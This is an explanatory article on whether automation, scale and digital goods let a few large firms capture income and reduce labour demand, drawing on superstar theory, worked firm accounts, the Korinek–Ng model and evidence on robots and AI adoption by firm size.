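# Do large technology firms concentrate wealth and labour demand? Automation, scale and the winner-take-all account

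## The claim, and the measures used to test it

The winner-take-all account of the digital economy holds that when firms sell software and online services, profits go to a few companies and their owners, while employers want fewer of the workers who used to earn mid-range wages. A firm can write a program once and serve the whole world with it, at little extra cost and with few employees. The usual examples are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few other large technology firms.

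People tend to state the account in one breath, which hides how many separate claims it contains. There are at least seven:

1. Digital goods are cheap to copy and distribute. Their *marginal cost*, the cost of serving one more customer, is close to zero. Most of the expense is *fixed cost*, such as writing the program, which does not grow with the number of customers.
2. *Automation*, the use of machines or software for tasks that workers did before, helps large firms most.
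3. Sales and profits concentrate in a few firms.
4. Labour's share of income falls.
5. The winning firms hire few workers, and mostly specialists.
6. Middle-paid work thins out across the economy.
7. The profits become the wealth of a few households.

Any of these claims can be true even if the one before or after it is false. Cheap copying might attract many rival sellers and push prices down, in which case the gain would go to buyers and not become concentrated. A company can dominate its industry and still share its profits with its staff. Middle-paid work might be declining because of imports or weaker unions. If pension funds held most of the shares, even enormous profits would reach many households. If each of the seven claims had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent (they aren't quite), the chance that all seven are true would be only about 21%.

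### Where the account came from

The winner-take-all account goes back to "The Economics of Superstars", a 1981 paper by the Chicago economist Sherwin Rosen about comedians, classical musicians and the like. As the Minneapolis Fed summarises it, Rosen observed that top performers earn far more than the second rank, though most of the audience can hardly tell them apart. His explanation, roughly, was that some technologies let one performer reach a huge audience.

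Robert Frank and Philip Cook, economists at Cornell and Duke, extended the idea to ordinary professions in "The Winner-Take-All Society" (1995). According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Winner-Take-All Society*, pay in the markets they described depends on relative performance, and most of it goes to a few people at the top. In *Falling Behind*, testimony to the US Congress, Frank (2007) contrasted this with piece-rate work, in which someone who assembles 101 widgets earns 1% more than a colleague who assembles 100. A software developer's pay depends on rank. Once buyers of tax software had settled on the best program, the others quickly disappeared, and the developer of TurboTax earned far more than rivals whose products may have been only slightly worse. Frank thought such markets had greatly benefited consumers and had also increased inequality.

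The account was weakest on evidence. Reason's *Losing Argument*, a review, found none beyond anecdotes about film stars and athletes, and suggested that stars' pay might have risen simply because cartels such as the Hollywood studio system had declined. Frank's own testimony partly supports that explanation. National television raised the earning power of baseball players from the 1950s on, but their salaries saw little real growth for decades because league rules stopped clubs from bidding for one another's players. Pay rose sharply only after a successful court challenge in 1975. Technology had increased the money available, but league rules determined who received it, and something similar could be true of the cases in every later version of the account.

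Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, applied the argument to internet companies. "Who Owns the Future?" (2013) opens by comparing Kodak, which had 140,000 employees, with Instagram, which had thirteen when Facebook bought it. The opening, published as Gizmodo's *Jaron Lanier wants you to get money for your Instagram photos*, argues that Instagram's value came from millions of users who contributed without pay, and that wealth then gathers around whoever runs the central computers. Lanier puts less weight on technology than this suggests. In an interview, Salon's *Jaron Lanier*, he says that no technology has ever had to create jobs. Twentieth-century societies chose to pay people even for pleasant work, he says, and internet firms broke that bargain by giving information away and making their money from advertising. In Princeton CITP's *Who Owns the Future?*, a blogger at the university's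 Center for Information Technology Policy who had not yet finished the book replied that Lanier was wrong to blame the internet at all for the fall of the middle class.

The fullest statement of the claim came in 2014, when Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT published a book on it. The summary of a talk on the book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*, describes an unprecedented economic "bounty" alongside stagnant median income and a falling share of people with jobs. *New World Order*, a magazine essay they wrote with the economist Michael Spence, sets out nearly the whole argument in brief. It distinguishes three kinds of technical change: one that favours skilled over unskilled workers, one that favours capital over labour, and a "superstar-based" kind that favours a few people over everybody else. They thought the superstar kind was taking over. More surprisingly,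 they argued that ordinary investors lose too. If anyone can copy software and robots cheaply, owning some is no great advantage, and the rewards go to whatever remains scarce, which they took to be people with new ideas.

Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, later built a formal model of this. It has three inputs: labour, capital, and a "bottleneck" that nobody can easily copy, such as exceptional talent or the one social network everyone has already joined. They had a decent reason for adding the third. In standard two-input models, automation makes firms bid for money to buy robots, so interest rates should rise, at least for a while. Real interest rates had been falling since the mid-1980s. (They were writing in November 2021, shortly before rates rose sharply, so this part of the case has aged.)

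The worry has since moved to artificial intelligence. In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described a future in which a few AI firms dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners. He also described the opposite scenario, in which AI helps the least experienced workers most, and declined to predict either.

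### One small company's accounts

Most of the measures in this debate are simple ratios, which can be illustrated with an invented company that sells appointment-booking software to dental clinics. If a thousand clinics each pay $2,000 a year, the company's annual *revenue* is $2 million.

It pays other firms $500,000 for hosting, card processing, electricity and rent, which leaves $1.5 million. This is the company's *value added*, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the national accounts, defines as output minus the goods and services used up in making it. Value added summed over all industries is gross domestic product. Adding up revenues instead would count the hosting bill twice, which is why economists prefer value added.

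Of the $1.5 million, the company pays $900,000 to its staff in wages and benefits, so its *labour share* is 900,000 divided by 1,500,000, or 60%. The other $600,000 (ignoring taxes on production) is its gross operating surplus. People often call the whole surplus "profit", though the Bureau of Economic Analysis glossary includes several things in it, among them the wear on equipment. If the company's computers and software lose $100,000 of value in the year, $500,000 is left, which is roughly what an accountant would report as *profit*. An economist would also subtract the normal return on the owners' capital. If they have $2 million tied up in the firm and could earn 5% on it elsewhere, that return is $100,000. The remaining $400,000 is profit in the strict sense, which might come from market power or from some asset rivals can't copy.

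That last subtraction matters for the winner-take-all account because it separates gains to capital in general from gains to a few owners. Benzell and colleagues report such a calculation for US non-financial corporations, which multiplies the stock of capital by the return that investors would require on it. By that measure, capital's share of income fell from 29.5% in 1984 to 17.1% in 2012. Labour's share also fell over those years, so the remainder grew. The result depends heavily on the required return, which nobody observes directly. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman think mismeasurement of that return is the most likely source of the remainder. Benzell and colleagues disagree, and point to other measures of profit that also rose.

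The *markup* is price divided by marginal cost. Serving one more clinic costs the company $400 ($250 in hosting and card fees and $150 in support staff's time), so the markup on a $2,000 subscription is 5. Accounting profit is only a quarter of revenue, because most of the gap between price and marginal cost pays for the programmers and the office. A high markup is therefore weak evidence of high profit in businesses with high fixed costs.

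*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), the central academic study in this field, uses a standard model in which a firm's labour share equals α/m, where α measures how strongly output responds to labour and m is the markup. If α is 0.7, a firm that sells at marginal cost pays 70% of its value added to workers, and a firm with a markup of 1.4 pays 50%. If the firm also has staff whose number does not depend on sales, their pay raises the labour share, but by less as the firm grows, because it is divided by a larger value added.

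The labour share is harder to measure for a whole economy than these sums suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the main US series, divides all compensation in a sector by the sector's value added. Some researchers subtract depreciation from value added first, which would raise the booking company's labour share from 60% to 64%. The main difficulty is self-employment income. As the Tax Foundation notes, a corporation reports wages and profits separately, but the income of an unincorporated business mixes the two, so statisticians have to estimate the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that owners earn the same per hour as employees. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this implied that owners' labour had earned more than their businesses' entire income. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the measured decline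 in the US labour share to this assumption.

A chief executive's salary counts as labour income, just as a cleaner's does, so the labour share can hold steady while pay at the top rises faster than everyone else's. Benzell and colleagues estimate that about 3% of US workers belong to a "superstar economy" of very high earners. They also estimate that this group's share of national income almost doubled between 1980 and 2016, a change that would not show up as a fall in the labour share.

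### Income and wealth

Everything so far has concerned *income*, which people receive over a period, whereas *wealth* is what they own at a given moment. If the booking company's owner takes out the $500,000 profit, that is a year's income. If a buyer would pay ten times profit for the company, the owner also has $5 million of wealth. That wealth can double overnight if buyers come to expect faster growth, even before profit rises.

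Wealth is much more unequally distributed than income. In Barr's figures for the United States, the highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of all income in 2024. The wealthiest tenth hold 59% of wealth, and the bottom half hold less than 3%. Evidence that profits have risen therefore does not establish what has happened to household wealth, which depends on who owns the shares and how the market values them.

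### Superstar firms and technology firms

Much of the best evidence on concentration and labour's share concerns *superstar firms*, which are highly productive companies with a large part of their industry's sales, high markups and low labour shares. The data cover a much wider range of firms than the technology companies, such as Google, that the term brings to mind. Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census from 1982 to 2012, which gave them 676 industries, 388 of them in manufacturing and the rest in retail, wholesale, services, utilities and transport, and finance. The census records are confidential, so Autor and colleagues cannot name any superstar firms they find.

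The theory also does not require digital products. In the formal model, tougher competition moves sales towards the most productive firms, and globalisation could have that effect among makers of cement or shoes. Autor and colleagues mention *network effects* (each user gains when more people use the product) and the falling price of information technology as related routes to the same result. They give the retailer Walmart as one example of a firm that gained from such technology. They say their evidence fits the idea that a high-tech "winner takes most" shift is the underlying cause, but is not a definitive causal test. A finding about superstar firms may well include the large technology firms, but how much of it is due to them has to be calculated separately.

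### Automation and scale

The account also conflates two causes, automation and scale. Automation means that software does a task a worker used to do, and scale means that one product serves everyone. Frank's remark that a handful of software developers replaced thousands of tax accountants involves both, since a single program does the accountant's task for millions of people.

Scale and automation would affect the booking company differently. It could scale by winning a thousand more clinics at the same price, or it could automate by keeping its thousand clinics and replacing its support staff with a chatbot that costs $50 per clinic.

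| | Today | Scale: twice the clinics | Automation: chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.00m | $4.00m | $2.00m | $4.00m |
| Purchases from other firms | $0.50m | $0.75m | $0.55m | $0.85m |
| Value added | $1.50m | $3.25m | $1.45m | $3.15m |
| Wages and benefits | $0.90m | $1.05m | $0.75m | $0.75m |
| Gross operating surplus | $0.60m | $2.20m | $0.70m | $2.40m |
| Labour share | 60% | 32% | 52% | 24% |
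| Markup | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Automation cuts the payroll and moderately lowers the labour share. Scale nearly halves the labour share even as the payroll grows, so a falling labour share at a successful firm does not mean the firm wants fewer workers.

Any lost work would be at other firms. Suppose the thousand new clinics switched from an identical rival, which then closed. The two firms together used to pay $1.8 million in wages and benefits, and the survivor pays $1.05 million for the same total sales. Their combined payroll has fallen by 42%, although no machine has taken over anyone's task. A researcher who looked for job losses only at firms that had installed new software would miss this decline, and one who looked only at the survivor would report that it was hiring.

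## How low marginal costs and worldwide reach favour a few firms

Suppose a program costs $1 billion to write and next to nothing to copy. Spread over 10 million users, the expense comes to $100 each, and over 500 million users it comes to $2. If the going price is $10, the firm with 500 million users makes $4 billion, while a rival with an equally good program and 10 million users loses $900 million. Plenty of older industries have billion-dollar fixed costs too, but their marginal costs usually drown out the difference. A car maker that spends $20,000 on building each car would have average costs of $20,100 at the smaller volume and $20,002 at the larger, a gap of half a percent. (Companies that sell AI also have considerable running costs, so they may fit the software pattern less well.)

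This helps explain why a big software firm is hard to dislodge. It doesn't explain how the firm became big, or why there is one such firm rather than five, since any rival that reached 500 million users would also get its cost down to $2. Some other factor must lead buyers to choose the same seller.

### Why buyers crowd towards one seller

In Rosen's theory of superstars, a small lead in quality can bring in most of the audience when two conditions hold. The first is cheap reproduction, as when a comedian tells a joke once, whether ten people or ten million are watching. The second is imperfect substitution, meaning that buyers won't accept more of a worse product in place of a better one. Bricklaying fails the second condition, because two slow bricklayers can build the same wall as one fast bricklayer. The fast one can therefore earn at most about twice as much as a slow one. Goldfarb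 and Tucker (2019), in *Digital Economics*, describe the extreme case, in which copies cost nothing and all buyers rank the products in the same order, so everyone buys the best one.

The spread of television allowed a fairly clean test of how market size affects pay. Early stations filmed their shows locally, so each new station enlarged the market for entertainers in one place. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, found that the launch of a station raised entertainers' pay most at the very top and hurt those below star level. In an earlier draft, Koenig estimated that top entertainers' audiences grew nearly threefold. When videotape later moved filming to the national level, the effect on local pay disappeared, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. This makes it hard to attribute the result to places that were getting richer anyway. But Koenig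 expects such effects only in special circumstances, because in many jobs two mediocre people can do as much as one very good one.

A lead in quality may not be necessary. Adler (2005) argues in *Stardom and Talent* that stars are often no more talented than many far less successful artists. People like to discuss an artist with others who know the work, so an artist who happens to start out slightly better known can keep gaining followers and become a star.

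Digital goods are unusually cheap to reproduce because information is *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Sending information abroad also costs almost nothing, so the potential audience is worldwide. But if anyone may copy a program, its price tends towards the cost of copying. To earn a profit, the owner must be able to exclude people, whether by patent, by copyright or by keeping the program on its own servers. Wikipedia, one of Goldfarb and Tucker's examples, is as cheap to copy as any commercial digital product and dominates its field, but it gives its articles away and has no shareholders who could profit.

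Network effects can favour the largest seller even when its product is no better. Genakos cites Metcalfe's law in *Market Power in the Digital Age*, a set of slides for a central bank conference. Under this law, the value of being connected to a network grows with the square of its size, so going from 10 million to 500 million users would raise the value 2,500-fold. The law treats every possible connection as equally valuable, which is surely wrong. A person gains far more when a cousin joins than when a stranger on another continent does. That is one reason WhatsApp can dominate messaging in Brazil and India while most people in Japan use LINE and most in South Korea use KakaoTalk.

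A large service can also improve by learning from its users. A search company records which results people click and uses the clicks to improve its ranking, which attracts more searches. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a machine-written wiki entry about a paper on AI markets, lists this feedback alongside scale, network effects and users' inertia as reasons why early competition among digital platforms gave way to one or a few firms. The benefit of more data probably tapers off. The error in a simple statistical estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many clicks cuts it only to a tenth, and a small rival may already have enough data for common searches. The extra data should help most with rare searches. In Darden's *The Power of Superstar Firms Amid the Pandemic*, the economist Anton Korinek suggests letting consumers take their data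 to a start-up, which would weaken the feedback.

### A model of one superstar firm

*The Macroeconomics of Superstars* (Korinek and Ng, 2017) presents a model of the whole economy built around low-cost copying and exclusive ownership. It starts with an industry in which many ordinary firms compete, so the price equals the cost of making one unit. An entrepreneur then uses software to automate a fraction γ (gamma) of the tasks. The software has a fixed cost ξ (xi) in each period, but it reduces the entrepreneur's cost per unit to (1−γ) times that of the ordinary firms. One of the paper's examples is a travel website that displaces tens of thousands of travel agents, though robots and business software in other industries would also fit the model.

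Two things limit the price. The ordinary firms could always come back, so the entrepreneur can't charge more than they did. Buyers also react to prices, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly: with ε = 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. A monopolist with no rivals to fear would charge ε/(ε−1) times marginal cost. The actual markup is the smaller of the two:

markup = min{1/(1−γ), ε/(ε−1)}

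Before the fixed cost, the entrepreneur's share of revenue is

profit share = min{γ, 1/ε}

The switch comes at γ = 1/ε in both formulas. To illustrate both sides of it, suppose travel agents used to charge $100 per booking and handled 1,000 bookings. The table sets ε at 2, ignores the fixed cost and holds wages constant.

| Share of tasks automated (γ) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
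| Marginal cost | $100 | $75 | $50 | $25 | $10 |
| Price | $100 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $20 |
| Bookings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Profit | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Labour demand (before = 100) | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 250 |

Up to γ = 0.5, travellers gain nothing from the new technology. The price stays at $100, sales don't change, and everything the website saves on labour and capital becomes profit. At γ = 0.5, labour demand has halved and profit is half of revenue. Beyond that point, the website earns more by cutting its price. At γ = 0.75, it charges $50 and sells four times as many bookings. Each booking needs a quarter of the original labour, so total labour demand returns to its original level.

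Labour's share of the industry's income does not recover. If workers received 60% of that income under the old technology, they receive 30% at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, even though at γ = 0.9 the industry needs two and a half times as much labour as it did at the start.

The fixed cost determines whether anyone writes the software, and worldwide reach spreads that cost over more bookings. At γ = 0.5 the entrepreneur gains $50 on each booking. Software that costs $10 million a year would therefore break even at 200,000 bookings a year, while a firm with 1,000 bookings would recover only $50,000. A firm that serves a continent can make a large profit from software that would not be worth writing for a single city.

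Korinek and Ng next extend automation from travel to every industry at once, to the same degree in each. In this version wages adjust until everyone has work, so there is no unemployment. Output grows by a factor of 1/(1−γ). Below the threshold γ = 1/ε, the workers' share of output falls by the same factor, so wages do not change. With ε = 2 and γ = 0.5, output doubles and the superstars receive the entire increase.

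Parts of the draft refer to falling wages, but in the algebra wages never fall. If they did, ordinary firms using the old technology could hire at the lower wage and undercut the superstars. Above the threshold, wages rise in line with output. At γ = 0.75, output is four times its original level and wages are twice theirs. Wages rise further if people save more and the stock of capital grows, which in the model happens only above the threshold. Korinek and Ng don't estimate γ for any actual economy, so it is unclear which side of the threshold workers are on now.

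It is also unclear whether the superstars' income is monopoly profit. Korinek and Ng show that a competitive economy would divide income in the same way if production needed a third input, a "superstar factor", besides labour and capital. This factor is similar to the bottleneck that Benzell and colleagues describe. Income shares alone are therefore not enough to tell a monopoly from scarce talent, and the remedies differ. If the government paid for the software and let every firm use it, the monopoly profit would vanish, but Korinek and Ng note that this would work much less well if only a few experts knew how to use the software.

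The 2017 draft is unfinished, with placeholders for some sections. By July 2019 the paper had a new title, which appears in the programme of the European Central Bank's *Challenges in the digital age* (2019), and a fuller manuscript is dated that December. According to a machine-written wiki entry named after the paper, *Digitization and the Macro-Economics of Superstars* (2026), the core formulas are the same. The revision adds a discussion of inflation and some data on US listed companies, whose spending on variable inputs had fallen to just over 60% of revenue by 2014. That fall fits the model, but it would fit any other cause of wider margins equally well, so it is better read as motivation for the theory than as a test of it.

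### What a second firm does to the markup

The results above depend heavily on the assumption that each industry has only one superstar. Suppose a second entrepreneur develops equally good software, and each firm decides how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given (Cournot competition). The markup then falls from ε/(ε−1) to 2ε/(2ε−1), or from 2 to 4/3 when ε = 2. The draft describes this as half the monopolist's markup, but by its formula the margin over cost falls from 100% to 33%.

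| | One firm, γ = 0.5 | Two firms, γ = 0.5 | One firm, γ = 0.75 | Two firms, γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $67 | $50 | $33 |
| Bookings | 1,000 | 2,250 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Combined profit | $50,000 | $37,500 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Profit share | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Labour demand (before = 100) | 50 | 112.5 | 100 | 225 |

The last row shows that, with the same software, a monopolist halves labour demand while two rivals raise it by an eighth. If enough firms had the software to push the price down to the marginal cost of $50, labour demand would double. In this example, labour demand falls because of the monopolist's price. Automation alone would have raised it, at least while demand is this elastic.

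A second firm may not find it worthwhile to enter. At γ = 0.75, a monopolist earns $100,000 before the fixed cost, while each of two rivals earns $37,500. If the software costs $60,000 a year, only one firm can operate profitably, because both would lose money if a second entered. In their slides for an IMF forum, *The Macro-Economics of Superstars* (2017), Korinek and Ng call this a natural monopoly and describe a trade-off between high markups and paying for the same innovation twice.

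A larger market weakens the barrier to entry. If demand doubled, each of the two rivals would earn $75,000, enough to cover the $60,000 fixed cost. Worldwide reach can therefore make room for competitors rather than shut them out, unless firms respond to the bigger market by spending more on their products, which raises the fixed cost.

Rivals rarely have equal costs, and in the model a gap in costs produces a larger gap in sales. If the leader's marginal cost is $25 and the follower's is $40, the leader gets about 85% of sales. A follower with a marginal cost of $50 gets none, although it is twice as efficient as the travel agents were.

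### Inelastic demand and locked-in users

The recovery of labour demand at γ = 0.75 depends on assuming ε = 2. With a single firm and ε = 1.5, labour demand regains its old level only when software does 96% of the work. With ε = 1.2, software must do 99.998% of the work, so in practice labour demand never recovers. If ε is 1 or less, a price cut never raises revenue, so the superstar keeps the old price however cheap production becomes, and its profit share is γ. Korinek and Ng call this a "dismal specter" because all the gains go to the superstars.

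Real demand could easily be in the unfavourable range. A booking fee is a small part of the cost of a trip, and few people would take four times as many trips because the fee had halved. The elasticity ε probably also changes as prices fall. People have limited time to travel or watch films, so demand might be elastic at first and become inelastic later.

In the model, network effects make the superstar more productive but don't change the markup or the division of income, because the markup depends only on how buyers respond to prices. This seems to follow from Korinek and Ng's treatment of network effects as a further saving on the cost of each extra unit. But in a messaging service or a social network, the main effect is that users hesitate to leave a service their friends use. They then respond less to the price, which lowers ε and raises the ceiling on the profit share, 1/ε. Genakos,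 who commented on the paper at the 2019 conference, listed network effects among the questions still to be studied and asked for more detailed work on single industries, since the mechanisms differ between them.

Exclusive ownership is usually limited too, because patents expire and competitors can often write a program that does the same job without copying any code. *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income* argues that non-rivalry lowers the cost of innovating as well as the cost of copying. In the resulting winner-take-all markets, firms have more market power but also face more risk, so a firm that holds nearly all of a market today may lose it to the next entrant. Large profits at any given moment can therefore coexist with fairly rapid turnover among the winners.

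### Markets that keep several sellers

Network effects need not produce a single winner if people can belong to several networks at once. In American cities, many drivers keep both Uber's and Lyft's apps open and take the better offer, and passengers can compare prices in seconds. A smaller company doesn't have to persuade anyone to leave the larger one, and Lyft has lasted for more than a decade as the smaller of the two. Uber can make switching less attractive, for instance by paying bonuses to drivers who complete several trips in a row, so how many companies survive depends partly on the terms they offer.

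Differences in taste also protect smaller sellers. The extreme winner-take-all result requires buyers to agree on what is best, and buyers of mobile apps don't. Goldfarb and Tucker report a study by Daniel Ershov in which easier search brought more variety and lower average quality to that market. They also describe a theory in which easier search helps both the most popular products and the niche ones, at the expense of those in the middle. The design of the search tool also matters. Recommendations based on what other buyers also bought will steer nearly everyone towards Harry Potter, while those based on what they bought *disproportionately* will turn up more obscure titles.

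Buyers also compare sellers less thoroughly than the theory assumes. According to Goldfarb and Tucker, large price differences between online sellers have persisted, partly because sellers make comparison difficult, for example by hiding the shipping fee until the last page. A small lead in price or quality is worth less when many customers never notice it.

Low entry costs have helped sellers most in publishing. Authors once needed a publisher to reach many readers, but can now upload a book themselves. Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, reports that more than a tenth of the titles on USA Today's weekly lists of 150 bestsellers in 2012 were originally self-published. Among romances, the share was over 40%. Because publishers are poor at predicting what readers will like, some of the books they would have rejected became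 hits.

Cheaper entry has given more musicians a chance to succeed, but it has not made their rewards much more equal. Spotify added nearly a million songs in 2017, and the number of new songs per year has more than tripled since digitization, yet the top few percent still account for most sales. Self-published authors depend on Amazon's Kindle system. Many sellers can compete fiercely on a platform while the company that owns it sets the terms on which they divide the money.

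## Why automation pays most for firms that are already large

Korinek and Ng's model starts with one entrepreneur who automates while everyone else keeps the old technology. In practice, the firm that automates first is usually already large, because it can spread the fixed cost over more sales.

Suppose a set of factory robots costs $2 million a year to lease, program and maintain, however many units the factory makes, and reduces the labour cost of each unit from $50 to $40. The robots pay for themselves at 200,000 units a year, so they would save money for a firm that makes 400,000 units and lose money for one that makes 100,000.

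Each additional unit now costs the large firm less to make, so it can cut its price and take customers from its rivals. It also needs fewer workers to supply those customers, since each worker makes 1,250 units a year instead of 1,000. The table shows an invented industry with one large firm and six smaller ones. The output figures are assumptions about how many customers would switch firms, and the numbers of workers are calculated from those figures.

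| | No robots | Robots cost $2m a year | Robots cost $0.5m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with robots | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Large firm's output (units) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 440,000 |
| Smaller firms' combined output (units) | 600,000 | 450,000 | 660,000 |
| Large firm's workers | 400 | 480 | 352 |
| Smaller firms' workers | 600 | 450 | 528 |
| All workers | 1,000 | 930 | 880 |
| Large firm's share of output | 40% | 57% | 40% |
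| Large firm's share of workers | 40% | 52% | 40% |

When robots cost $2 million, only the large firm buys them. Its share of output rises by 17 percentage points, but its share of workers rises by only 12 because robots produce some of the extra output. If the cost then falls to $500,000, robots become worth buying for a firm that makes 50,000 units a year. The smaller firms each make 75,000 by then, so they buy robots too and win back their customers. Concentration returns to its starting level, but the industry employs 12% fewer people than before any firm had robots.

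### Robots and concentration in American manufacturing

Large firms in the United States are much more likely to use robots than smaller ones. According to census figures in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by Firooz, Liu and Wang, 8.7% of manufacturers used robots in 2016–2018, but those firms employed 45% of manufacturing workers. Across the whole economy, 5.1% of firms in the top percentile of their industry by employment used robots, compared with 1.7% of firms between the median and the 75th percentile.

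Firooz and colleagues examined whether robot use was associated with concentration across 12 manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. For each industry, they measured the number of robots per thousand workers and the shares of sales and employment held by the top 1% of listed firms.

A correlation between robot use and industry concentration could mislead. If a few firms in an industry became much better managed, they might buy robots and also take over the market, so the two would rise together even though better management caused both. Economists deal with this by using an *instrument*, a variable that is linked to American robot use but has no other connection with American concentration. Here the instrument is robot use one year earlier in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden.

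The estimate uses only the part of American robot use that European robot use predicts. An earlier draft of the paper, Firooz, Liu and Wang (2023), explains this choice most clearly. The European countries adopted robots before the United States did, partly because their populations were ageing faster, so their robot use should reflect worldwide progress in robotics. A change of management at an American machinery maker, by contrast, shouldn't affect how many robots Danish and Italian machinery makers had the year before.

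On this estimate, an industry with one standard deviation more robots has a top-1% sales share about 9 percentage points higher, where the average share is 31%. The paper's introduction gives the difference as 10 points. Without the instrument, it is 5 points. The top firms' share of employment does not change significantly with or without the instrument.

Robot use varies so much between industries that one standard deviation means more than ten times as many robots per worker. Robots per worker in American manufacturing have roughly quadrupled since the early 2000s. By the same estimates, a fourfold rise would go with about 5 points more concentration, or 3 when estimated without the instrument.

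This evidence calls for caution. European robot use is a weak predictor of American robot use, though the sales result holds under a test designed for weak instruments. A worldwide shock might have raised both robot use and concentration. Robots might also have helped strong European firms to drive out weak ones, which would leave the American leaders with more sales abroad. The sample leaves out car making, a heavy user of robots, because the industry had fewer than ten listed firms. The estimates for sales and employment are too noisy to differ significantly, so the evidence that robots widen the gap between the two is weak. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, and the effect is presented as causal in the 2023 draft but not in the later version.

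### What happens when robots get cheap

Firooz and colleagues also built a model to see how much of the rise in concentration cheaper robots could explain. Firms in the model differ in productivity. Each can produce with labour alone or pay a recurring fixed cost to use robots as well. (Hubmer and Restrepo use a similar fixed cost to explain the fall in labour's share of income.)

The relative price of robots fell by about 40% between 2002 and 2016. In the model, a fall of that size raises the top 1% of firms' share of sales from 26.2% to 27.7% and their share of employment by 1 point. The four largest firms' actual share of sales in the average manufacturing industry rose by about 3 points between 1997 and 2012, so cheaper robots account for about 49% of the increase.

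Without the fixed cost, every firm in the model uses robots, and the price of robots has no effect on concentration. With the fixed cost but constant markups, the same fall in robot prices explains about 95% of the rise in concentration, which Firooz and colleagues find implausible. In their preferred version, large firms raise their markups as they grow, which restrains their sales. The 49% figure therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how large firms set prices.

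The most important result for the winner-take-all account is that cheaper robots could eventually reduce concentration. They help firms that already have robots, which raises concentration, but they also lead more firms to buy them, which lowers it. At recent prices the first effect is stronger. If robots become cheap enough, the second becomes stronger, as medium-sized firms automate and take sales back from the top 1%. This is still a prediction, since fewer than one in ten American manufacturers had robots at the time of the census. But it means that we can't assume from the past trend that more automation will always bring more concentration.

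### Europe, information technology and services

European evidence gives some support to both parts of this account. Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner (2020), in *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, combined robot counts for 14 manufacturing industries with company accounts from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden for 2004 to 2013. In industries that added more robots, productivity rose among the fifth of firms that were already the most productive and barely changed among the rest. The tenth of firms with the highest markups raised them further, while most others had to reduce theirs. Profits relative to sales also rose most among the top firms.

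A doubling of an industry's robots was associated with a fall of about 5% in the sales of the smallest tenth of firms. Larger firms' gains were spread more widely than a winner-take-all account would suggest. They were clearest in the seventh, eighth and ninth tenths by size, while the estimate for the largest tenth was somewhat lower and not statistically significant. The shift still favoured firms that spend relatively little on labour, because pay came to 16% of sales in the largest fifth of firms and 28% in the smallest fifth.

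These results are also limited by their data, which show how many robots each industry had but not which firms owned them. When Südekum and colleagues use robot installations in other countries as an instrument, the gains in productivity and markups among top firms are no longer statistically significant. With a more flexible method of estimating markups, the rise in markups among those firms disappears.

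They found no such pattern for computers, software or databases. They suggest this is because the fixed cost of these technologies has fallen so far that most manufacturers already use them, which is roughly what we would expect for robots if their fixed cost fell as far. They add that software may matter more in services, which their data don't cover.

Other research on information technology does find an advantage for large firms. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard found that French firms use information technology more intensively as they grow, so a fall in its price helps large firms most. This account relies on a summary by Südekum and colleagues of an early version of the study. James Bessen found that industries became more concentrated where firms used *proprietary* systems, which they build themselves or have built to order. The difference between proprietary and standard software may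 reconcile the findings. Any firm can buy a standard accounting program for a small fee, but a custom system for managing stock across a thousand shops has a large fixed cost and is of little use to a firm with two shops.

Service firms also need more workers to grow. As Firooz and colleagues report, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found that employment concentration in the United States stayed flat or fell between 1977 and 2013 in every broad sector except services, wholesale and retail. Sales concentration rose in most sectors over roughly the same period. Top service firms grew largely by opening in new towns. A restaurant chain can plan menus and purchasing once for every branch, but each new branch needs cooks and waiters. Technology with a fixed cost can concentrate employment nearly as much as sales when it is used for planning and people still do the work.

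### AI adoption by firm size

Large firms have also been quicker to adopt AI. In spring 2026, about 20% of American businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Among firms with 250 or more employees the figure was 35%, the highest of any size class, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's customer records show a similar gap among American listed companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, compares companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with companies that hadn't. The median buyer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-buyer. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely to buy than the rest. Among buyers, though,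 larger companies used it less per employee. Some non-buyers may have been using a competitor's product.

A company can subscribe to ChatGPT without building anything, so the fixed costs that give large firms an advantage are probably those of finding uses for the tool, reorganising work around it and training staff. Chatterji and colleagues found some evidence for this. Companies that had built up more research spending and more administrative and marketing spending per employee by 2021 were more likely to subscribe in 2024–2025. The link with administrative and marketing spending weakened and was no longer statistically significant when they excluded technology and other research-heavy sectors.

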